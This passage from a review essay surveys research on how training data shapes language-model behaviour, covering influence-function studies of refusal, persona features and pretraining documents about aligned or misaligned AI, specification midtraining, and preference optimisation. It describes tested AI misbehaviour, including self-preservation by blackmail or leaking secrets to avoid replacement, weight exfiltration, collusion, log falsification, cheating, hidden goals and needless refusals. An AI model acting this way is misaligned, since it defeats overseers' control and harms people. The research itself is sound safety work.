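Luo and colleagues studied this puzzle in September 2026. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 SFT examples by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They then retrained the model with those examples deleted, doubled in weight, or given new responses. The new responses either said that the model couldn't answer or replied willingly to the same prompt.

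Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and deleting or doubling more of them didn't help. Rewriting the examples had a large effect. The largest model originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Replacing the responses that had the most positive influence scores with abstentions raised this to 59.7%, and replacing those with the most negative scores raised it to 63.3%. Replacing random responses with abstentions raised it to 50.2%.

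They repeated the experiment with safety refusals in the same model. The table shows results on two collections of harmful requests, where higher scores are safer. "Top-ranked" examples are those that most support refusal according to their influence scores.

| Change to 1,600 examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Delete top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Delete random | 0.806 | 0.763 |
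| Rewrite top-ranked as refusals | 0.859 | 0.880 |
| Rewrite random as refusals | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite top-ranked as compliance | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Rewrite random as compliance | 0.631 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that influence functions ranked as teaching refusal had less effect than deleting random ones. Rewriting them as willing replies halved the HarmBench score. The ranking mattered little on WildJailbreak, where rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage. Rewriting examples towards refusal worsened the score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

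The one-parameter model helps explain why rewriting has a so much stronger effect than deletion. With data of 0, 0, 0 and 1, deleting one of the zeros raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.33. Changing that zero to −1 instead lowers the mean to 0, a change three times as large and in the opposite direction. Most of that effect comes from the new value. Similarly, a rewritten response adds new content to the training data, so its effect is poor evidence of what the model had learned from the old response. Luo and colleagues likewise warn against treating rewriting as a test of the influence formula.

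Examples from both ends of the influence ranking were good targets for rewriting, and choosing examples by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, worked about as well. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions. The scores seem to have identified the part of the dataset relevant to the behaviour without reliably predicting what would happen if it were removed. This is useful to a developer who wants to strengthen a behaviour, but much less useful for judging whether the behaviour would survive without the people who wrote the examples.

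The refusal results don't necessarily contradict those of Rosser and Lee, who did filter refusal out. They removed 10% or 25% of their data, and got their best results with a probe and an AI judge. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC scores to remove 2.5% of a dataset that already included a good deal of safety training. The refusals that remained may well have been enough to keep the model refusing.

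### Tracing a character back to web pages

If SFT examples explain so little, the behaviour may come from text the model saw earlier in training. OpenAI found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned personas and become more active in models with emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar features in four open models and then examines what sort of text those features might come from.

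They first checked that the features affect behaviour. Strengthening a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in an aligned 27-billion-parameter model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning it on harmful advice. They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked them by how strongly each page activated the features. The top pages often involved villains, domination and manipulation. Many were blog posts, opinion pieces or fan descriptions of fictional characters.

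When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on these human-written pages, though, the models did not become coherently misaligned. The highest misaligned rate was 4.6%, in a run where nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. They then had an AI model write prompts and responses inspired by the same pages. Training on those pairs produced misaligned rates of up to 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Similar pairs inspired by random pages gave 4% in the same model, so the subject matter contributed something, but so did the question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing, which the experiment can't separate.

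This is weaker evidence about origins than an influence score would be. A page that activates a feature now may not have helped create it, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these pages were in the models' training data. The documents Vetter and colleagues traced all relate to misaligned features. They also found features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant, and strengthening one of these cut a misaligned model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. But they didn't look for the web pages behind these features, so we still don't know where the well-behaved character comes from.

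### What a failed removal leaves open

A behaviour may survive the removal of examples that helped to teach it, as with redundant inputs. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole training mixture. These are different hypotheticals, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another.

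A removal may fail because the behaviour is spread across all the data. If every example nudges the model slightly towards presenting both sides, no 10% of them matters much more than any other 10%. Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the examples that the judge had linked to this behaviour, and it weakened at the same pace as under random removal, as we would expect if every example contributed a little.

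The behaviour may instead have been there before SFT began. OLMo-3's developers used some of the same instruction data in midtraining and SFT. When Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it moved towards the fine-tuned model on almost every behaviour and matched it on some. Refusal again did not change. They therefore suspect that SFT mostly brings out an existing assistant character. If so, filtering SFT data comes too late, and researchers have to look for people's contribution in earlier stages. Filtering was only somewhat more effective when they started from the model as it was before midtraining, which fits this explanation less well because that model could barely act as an assistant.

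The attribution method may also have missed the right examples, and there is good evidence that this happens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. With one document per fact, EK-FAC picked out the right one 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered only 45% of those documents. TRAK, another popular method, fell from about 90% to less than 10%, while a plain keyword search did well throughout.

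Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. If a model predicts a token with probability *p*, the usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 1 − *p*. Once the model is 99% sure of a token, this factor is only 0.01, even if the token states the fact being traced. Averaging over a long document then obscures the remaining signal. Using a different loss and scoring each document only by its most influential tokens improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. A stock phrase such as "your feelings are valid" might be hard to trace for the same reason, since the model soon learns to predict it with confidence.

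For toxic language, *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that standard influence functions were ineffective at picking out harmful training records. According to Matlin and colleagues, deleting the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced a small model's toxicity by no more than 10%. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Results from standard influence functions alone might have led researchers to conclude that the toxicity had no particular source.

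However, a bad ranking can't explain everything that Rosser and Lee saw. Their coding-only experiment didn't use a ranking, and it left out nearly all the conversations that could have taught political leanings or balanced answers, yet both behaviours still appeared. More likely, these behaviours were taught by examples spread across the data or were already present before SFT. The validation of feelings is harder to explain. SFT probably taught it, since it was weaker after coding-only training and the "Okay" prompt didn't fully bring it out, but none of the methods found examples whose removal made a difference.

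The study was small, which limits how far its findings apply to the models people use. After the short training run, only 49% of the model's responses were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo-3 model. The experiment covered SFT but not preference training or reinforcement learning, and only one of the seven behaviours, refusal, clearly concerns safety. Full SFT uses a hundred times as much data and can change every weight, so it may teach behaviours that a LoRA adapter trained on a 1% sample can only bring out if they are already in the model. If so, filtering would have more to remove.

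## How much does pretraining text supply?

If a model's character comes mostly from its pretraining text, writing about AI is an obvious source to examine. Much of it, from safety research to science fiction, describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model acting as an AI assistant might imitate them. The researcher Alex Turner called this idea self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. Text about well-behaved AI might likewise make models behave better.

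### Changing only the text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested both directions by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They compared four conditions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, with whatever it happens to say about AI.
- **Filtered:** similar text, after a blocklist had removed most mentions of AI.
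- **Misaligned documents added:** the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a harmful option.
- **Aligned documents added:** the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs that take the good option, often after considering the harmful one.

The synthetic documents are written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, film summaries and so on. They make up about 1% of the training text.

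The team measured the alignment prior using 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model discovers a way to copy its weights to an outside server and can either do so or report the vulnerability. The misaligned action always offers something that would help an AI with almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In the prompt, the team told the model that it is an AI and asked it to answer with a single letter. Each result is an average over eight versions of the prompt, which combine four wordings with both orders of the options.

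Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published material on AI safety. The team generated matching documents for the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, roughly 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. These held-out scenarios test whether a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 preference pairs. For the post-trained results below, the system prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

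| Misaligned rate | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, article scenarios | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out scenarios and through post-training. They also lowered average scores across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. Filtering helped much less, and combining it with the aligned documents was only slightly better than using the documents alone. However, the held-out scenarios came from the same AI writer, with the same format and similar themes, so they test generalization only to similar dilemmas.

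The effect of ordinary web text is harder to interpret. A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the team averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest order bias, which pulls its rate towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect how well the models handle the format. Still, the models can learn misaligned expectations from text. The base models chose the misaligned option 67% of the time when the team added misaligned documents only in midtraining, and 74% of the time when it added them only in the final 1% of training.

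The blocklist was also broad. It removed any page that mentioned an AI company or a term such as "large language models", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". One page it removed reported on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. So the comparison shows the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, and we can't use it to determine how much of that effect came from removing stories about evil machines.

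After post-training, adding the system prompt "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's misaligned rate from 35% to 41%, and from 29% to 39% on the held-out scenarios. It made almost no difference in the filtered model. We would expect this pattern if ordinary text gives the phrase "AI assistant" bad associations. But the prompt also made no difference in the model with added misaligned documents, which should have had the worst associations.

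### Misaligned documents and a better final model

The study's most awkward result is that the same model had the highest misaligned rate of the four models before post-training but a rate of 21% afterwards, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. On held-out scenarios, its rate was less than half the unfiltered model's.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. Other researchers have reported similar effects with toxic text. The explanation would have to depend on timing or quantity, because the models that received misaligned documents only late in training, and with a tenth as many tokens, ended up at 42% and 43%. It also doesn't obviously explain why the model's misaligned rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when misaligned documents still made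 up the same share of the data. The team could not find a mistake in the set-up that would explain the drop.

This may have been a quirk of one training run, since the team trained each model only once and their error bars cover only variation between prompts. The evidence that aligned documents help is much stronger, because the benefit appeared in six models, with filtered and unfiltered text and with the documents added at three points. All six ended up between 7% and 14% after post-training with the same system prompt.

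The misaligned documents made the base model 6 points worse and the finished assistant 13 points better. If this result is real, it is harder to judge what pretraining text contributes by testing base models, because a test of the base model alone would have suggested that these documents made the assistant worse.

On the article scenarios, the aligned documents alone cut the misaligned rate by 35.5 points, and post-training with the system prompt alone cut it by 11. Together they cut it by 35.4, so post-training made almost no further difference once the documents were in place. Averaging each one's effect when added first and when added second credits the documents with about 30 points and post-training with about 5.5.

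This does not mean that post-training is generally weak, because its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the scenarios are about deception and power. A model can evidently also reach a low rate of misaligned choices without the synthetic documents. With the same system prompt, other developers' assistants of about the same size, which predate those documents, chose the misaligned option 8% of the time (OLMo 2 7B), 13% (OLMo 3 7B) and 19% (Llama 2 7B).

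### The same documents in a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage.

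All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The models did about equally well on science and programming tests, so differences in ability should not distort the comparison.

On the two-choice scenarios, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out scenarios. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

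In chat, the order largely disappeared. The researchers ran seven tests, including one that measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models and another built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The models trained with aligned documents and those trained with misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The models trained with aligned documents did better on a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while those trained with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

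Both models did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model. But the third model skipped that training stage and got no neutral documents instead, so the extra training might have helped the other two whatever the documents were about.

The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The three models' average results on these tests were statistically indistinguishable. The model with aligned documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved checking a long document. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents. It improved the results of every chat test except blackmail, even though none of the training tasks was about safety.

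### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | o4-mini-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late in training | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Post-training | Demonstrations and preference pairs, some about safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, none about safety |
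| Form of answer | A single letter | Reasoning, then an answer or action |
| Main tests | Two-choice scenarios | The same scenarios, chat tests and agentic tests |

When the documents were added is unlikely to explain much. Tice and colleagues also tried adding them after midtraining, which is close to what OpenAI did. That version used 500 million tokens, and its misaligned rate after post-training was 9%, the same as with ten times as much text spread over all of training. The amount of text is therefore also a weak explanation, at least for a small model. A larger model with more pretraining might need more text, which OpenAI lists as a possibility.

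Post-training is a more likely explanation. The original study did not include reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning seems to weaken what models learn from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, training a Gemma model on documents about a fictional charter made it follow the charter 34 percentage points more often after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without reasoning. A similar effect could have narrowed the gaps between OpenAI's models. All three also scored high, which left less room for a difference.

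The choice of tests probably matters most. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect in the one test they both used. The negative results come from chat and agentic tests that the original study didn't run, because its models were too small to work as agents. The study describes its tests as measuring propensities, without testing whether a model would carry out a misaligned action.

Another of their experiments shows how much the similarity between documents and test can matter. They midtrained filtered models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. About 880 million tokens of this fiction improved the scenario scores much less than documents written to match the scenarios did. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a dilemma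 about copying its own weights. A larger model might do better. The difference matters because developers also want good behaviour in situations nobody has foreseen, and they can't write matching documents for those.

### Text that changes what later training teaches

OpenAI's reasoning training contained nothing about values, so whatever the model had learned from the documents had to affect its conduct without help from that training. Documents may have more effect when later training includes examples that they help the model interpret. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) develop this idea by training a model on synthetic documents about its specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should behave and why. They then fine-tune the model on demonstrations.

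In their simplest example, a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might learn to favour affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese, because the examples fit all three. The team wrote one specification that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to a liking for America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

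The first model generalised to preferring cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second generalised to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the demonstration conversations about cheese showed these values less strongly, so the documents and the demonstrations interacted.

This interaction has proved hard to reproduce consistently. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment with six models and calculated, for each value *T*,

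*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

A positive interaction means that the documents and the cheese conversations together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results (two values in each of six models), seven were positive, one of them only marginally, and five were too close to zero to count. Llama showed the largest interaction for America (0.16) but none for affordability. In three of the models, the America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Text about a value often shifts the model towards that value by itself, which is a simpler effect than changing what the model learns from later examples. The original experiment averaged four training runs, and the reproduction used one per model.

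The method has a clearer effect on safety. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, why reasoning that the end justifies the means tends to fail, and, drawing on Buddhist philosophy, how a model might accept its own impermanence. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were all short conversations, so the model had seen no examples of this kind of work.

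| Rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Adding the documents to the demonstrations lowered the rate of harmful behaviour by a further 43 percentage points in one model and 7 in the other, even though the two models were the same size and came from the same developer. The documents alone had a much smaller effect than the combination. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* closely reproduced these results, both with the published models and with new training runs. It also found that the rate of harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the specification.

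Documents can also reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs. With 41 million tokens of specification text, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a given rate. The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions came close to zero on the test.

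An experiment on a much larger model gives some support to the idea that documents shape what a model learns in later training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which AIs may misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

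The model trained on the documents had an average misaligned rate of 17% on six broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and nearly the same prompts but no documents. The tests included an open-ended version of the two-choice scenarios, so a dose similar to OpenAI's changed more than the choice between two letters. But the benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it gives harmful advice, which requires no midtraining, did better on risky advice and about as well on broader misalignment.

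### Explanations and worked examples

Li and colleagues tested whether it helps to explain the reasons for a specification's rules. They compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one with explanations of the values behind the rules and one with the rules divided into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations worked better than subrules against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5 this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

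Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference between training on rules with and without reasons. They taught gpt-oss-20b one of three constitutions with the same rules, using documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. But in the constitution that gave reasons, every other rule followed from loyalty to America. For instance, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That hardly explains why harm is bad, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one. It does suggest that a reason helps only if it is relevant to the rule.

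Their models also did no better on agentic tests like the ones the Qwen models did well on. Two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than before the training, and the third about as often. The constitutions told the model to avoid harm and be honest, but unlike the Qwen specification, they did not discuss self-preservation at length. This fits the pattern in the other studies, where documents helped most when they dealt with the situation in the test. But Anthropic has reported gains on agentic tests from documents about Claude's constitution, so a broader specification may sometimes be enough.

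Documents may also work partly because they contain demonstrations, so some of what looks like learning from principles may be learning from examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used a charter with seven clauses for assigning crews to trading ships. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the clauses, while the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. When the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models.

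The advantage of documents over ordinary fine-tuning data is easy to overstate. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that a model trained on some 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. But the documents gave the model 5.12 million tokens to learn from, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

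### From a chosen letter to conduct

In a two-choice test, a model only has to recognise the better of two actions that someone has already written out. An agent has to notice that there is a choice at all, often in the middle of another task, and taking the good option may mean giving up the goal it was working towards. Tice and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, and 99% of the time when prompted to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. A capable model can evidently tell which answer fits which character, but that doesn't establish which character it will act as when it works as an agent.

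A high misaligned rate on the two-choice scenarios is still a useful warning, at least if it is well above what guessing would produce. When the team fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the models' rates on the scenarios rose substantially, and all four became broadly misaligned in free-form answers, including the one trained on aligned documents. A low rate is weaker evidence of good conduct, because OpenAI's three models differed on the scenarios but could not be told apart as agents.

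On this evidence, people's ordinary writing about AI contributes little to alignment and may do some harm. Documents that AI models write to researchers' instructions can account for most of a model's good answers on a two-choice test. They can also greatly improve an agent's conduct if they address the relevant temptation and the developer adds matching demonstrations.

None of the experiments measures how much human writing on subjects other than AI contributes to alignment. The filtered base model had seen very little about AI but still chose the aligned action 69% of the time, so it must have learned to prefer such actions from other text. Ordinary stories, arguments, laws and advice are full of judgements about lying, loyalty and harm. Measuring their effect would require training a model without them, and it is hard to see how that would leave enough text to teach the model language.

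## What do demonstrations and preference labels add?

Researchers disagree about what post-training adds to a base model, which may already lean towards good behaviour. Some think demonstrations and preference labels teach the model new behaviour, including values it didn't have. Others think the demonstrations and labels select one of the many characters the base model can already write. Selection would need much less human input, but people's choice of character would still decide how the model behaves.

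### A thousand examples

The selection account draws heavily on *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment at Meta in which researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, including GPT-4 and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They rated the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%.

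Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. By "alignment" they mostly meant being a useful assistant. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit.

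Later work suggests that fine-tuning teaches models more than style, though they learn style fastest. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on tasks such as mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but task performance kept rising as a power law in the number of examples. The models also learned to use facts more recent than their pretraining data. People who compare answers by overall impression, as LIMA's raters did, may mostly notice style and formatting, which stop improving early.

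Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute by measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task. They define

*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T*, given access to the model weights *θ*.

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. Nobody can compute its minimum length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. Getting the best performance from a base model could take megabytes or gigabytes, while a post-trained model needed far less. This suggests that the model gained the ability in pretraining and that post-training greatly shortened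 the program needed to use it.

The experiments measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result is weak evidence about values. Even if alignment adds only a few kilobytes to a base model, those kilobytes could determine whether the model is safe, because an instruction to refuse harmful requests is no longer than an instruction to fulfil them.

### Selecting a character

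Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present the current version of the selection account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that during pretraining a model learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems because it has to predict what each would write. In their account, post-training then refines the model's representation of one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of the behavior users see.

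A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. Let *h* be a hypothesis about what sort of character is speaking. Training on response *y* to prompt *x* shifts the model's beliefs according to Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*y* | *x*, *h*).

Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being competent and honest. A malicious Assistant inserts a security hole half the time, and an honest one does so by accident 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After one example of insecure code, the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. This would explain why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. If the user had asked for insecure code, either Assistant would write it, so the example would not be evidence of malice. Adding such a request to the training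 prompts does prevent most of the broader misalignment.

Other evidence also supports this. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and it's hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories whose characters reacted to the same trigger in opposite ways. The assistant then reacted like the character that most resembled an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions associated with personality traits in early pretraining checkpoints could still strengthen the same traits after post-training.

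Some evidence fits this account less well. Marks and colleagues cite work in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire an ability that the base models lacked. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when it was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, and are unsure how complete even the looser one is.

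Post-training may also make other characters harder to reach. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting what people did in bargaining, persuasion and other repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to textbook behaviour, the post-trained models won about four times as often as the base models. Post-training seems to move a model from what people do towards what they approve of. Telling the post-trained models to predict a human, or to play selfishly, didn't close the gap. If post-training had changed only the default character and left the others intact, these instructions should have helped.

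I find it plausible, on this evidence, that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining supplied.

 The base model contains villains as well as helpers, though, so people still have to supply the evidence that picks out a good character.

### What a preference label can change

A preference label records only that one answer to a prompt, *y*_w (the winner), is better than another, *y*_l (the loser). The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

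P(*y*_w beats *y*_l) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

Developers fit the reward model *r* to the recorded choices, then train the language model *π* to maximise its average reward minus a penalty of *β* times its distance from the starting model, *π*_ref. With the standard measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best solution is

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*),

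where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the formula, preference training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose labellers choose answers of type A over type B 55% of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With *β* at 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. A model that gave type A answers 20% of the time would now give them 65% of the time. If it gave them only 1% of the time, the same labels would raise that to 7%, and an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. In theory, preference training selects among answers the model already gives. In practice, training stops before reaching this solution, and a network generalises from one answer to others.

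Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log[*π*(*y* | *x*)/*π*_ref(*y* | *x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*).

Both answers have the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels when this goes into the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

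*L*_DPO = −average of log σ(*β* log[*π*(*y*_w | *x*)/*π*_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*_l | *x*)/*π*_ref(*y*_l | *x*)]).

Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels. If both take the same position on immigration but the preferred one has a clearer layout, the model learns to favor the clearer layout. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster.

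### Which stage sets a model's values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' opinions through both stages. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular datasets. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, repeating each question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

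The choice of demonstrations made a large difference. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on the examples also changed the opinions the model expressed.

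Preference training on two standard datasets then had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They suspected that the winning and losing answers expressed values that were too similar, so they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points, compared with 2 points on a standard dataset. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way, as we would expect from the worked example above when the preferred answer starts out rare.

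Even on the new, higher-contrast pairs, reinforcement learning with a reward model left opinions almost unchanged unless the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The effect of a label therefore depends on both the contrast between the answers and how far the training method lets the model move.

In their September 2026 study, Sencar and colleagues tested whether their scholars' demonstrations and preference labels improved a model's answers by the standards of the chosen ethical framework. They trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, all with ordinary SFT and DPO, using about 2.9 million examples and 195,000 preference pairs. One version was also trained on the scholars' demonstrations, and another on both the demonstrations and 5,386 additional preference pairs. Three senior scholars then compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing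 which version had written them.

| Comparison | Preferred the version with more expert data | Preferred the other version | Tie or both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations added to ordinary training | 51.3% | 14.4% | 34.2% |
| Preference pairs added to the demonstrations | 28.0% | 20.9% | 51.1% |

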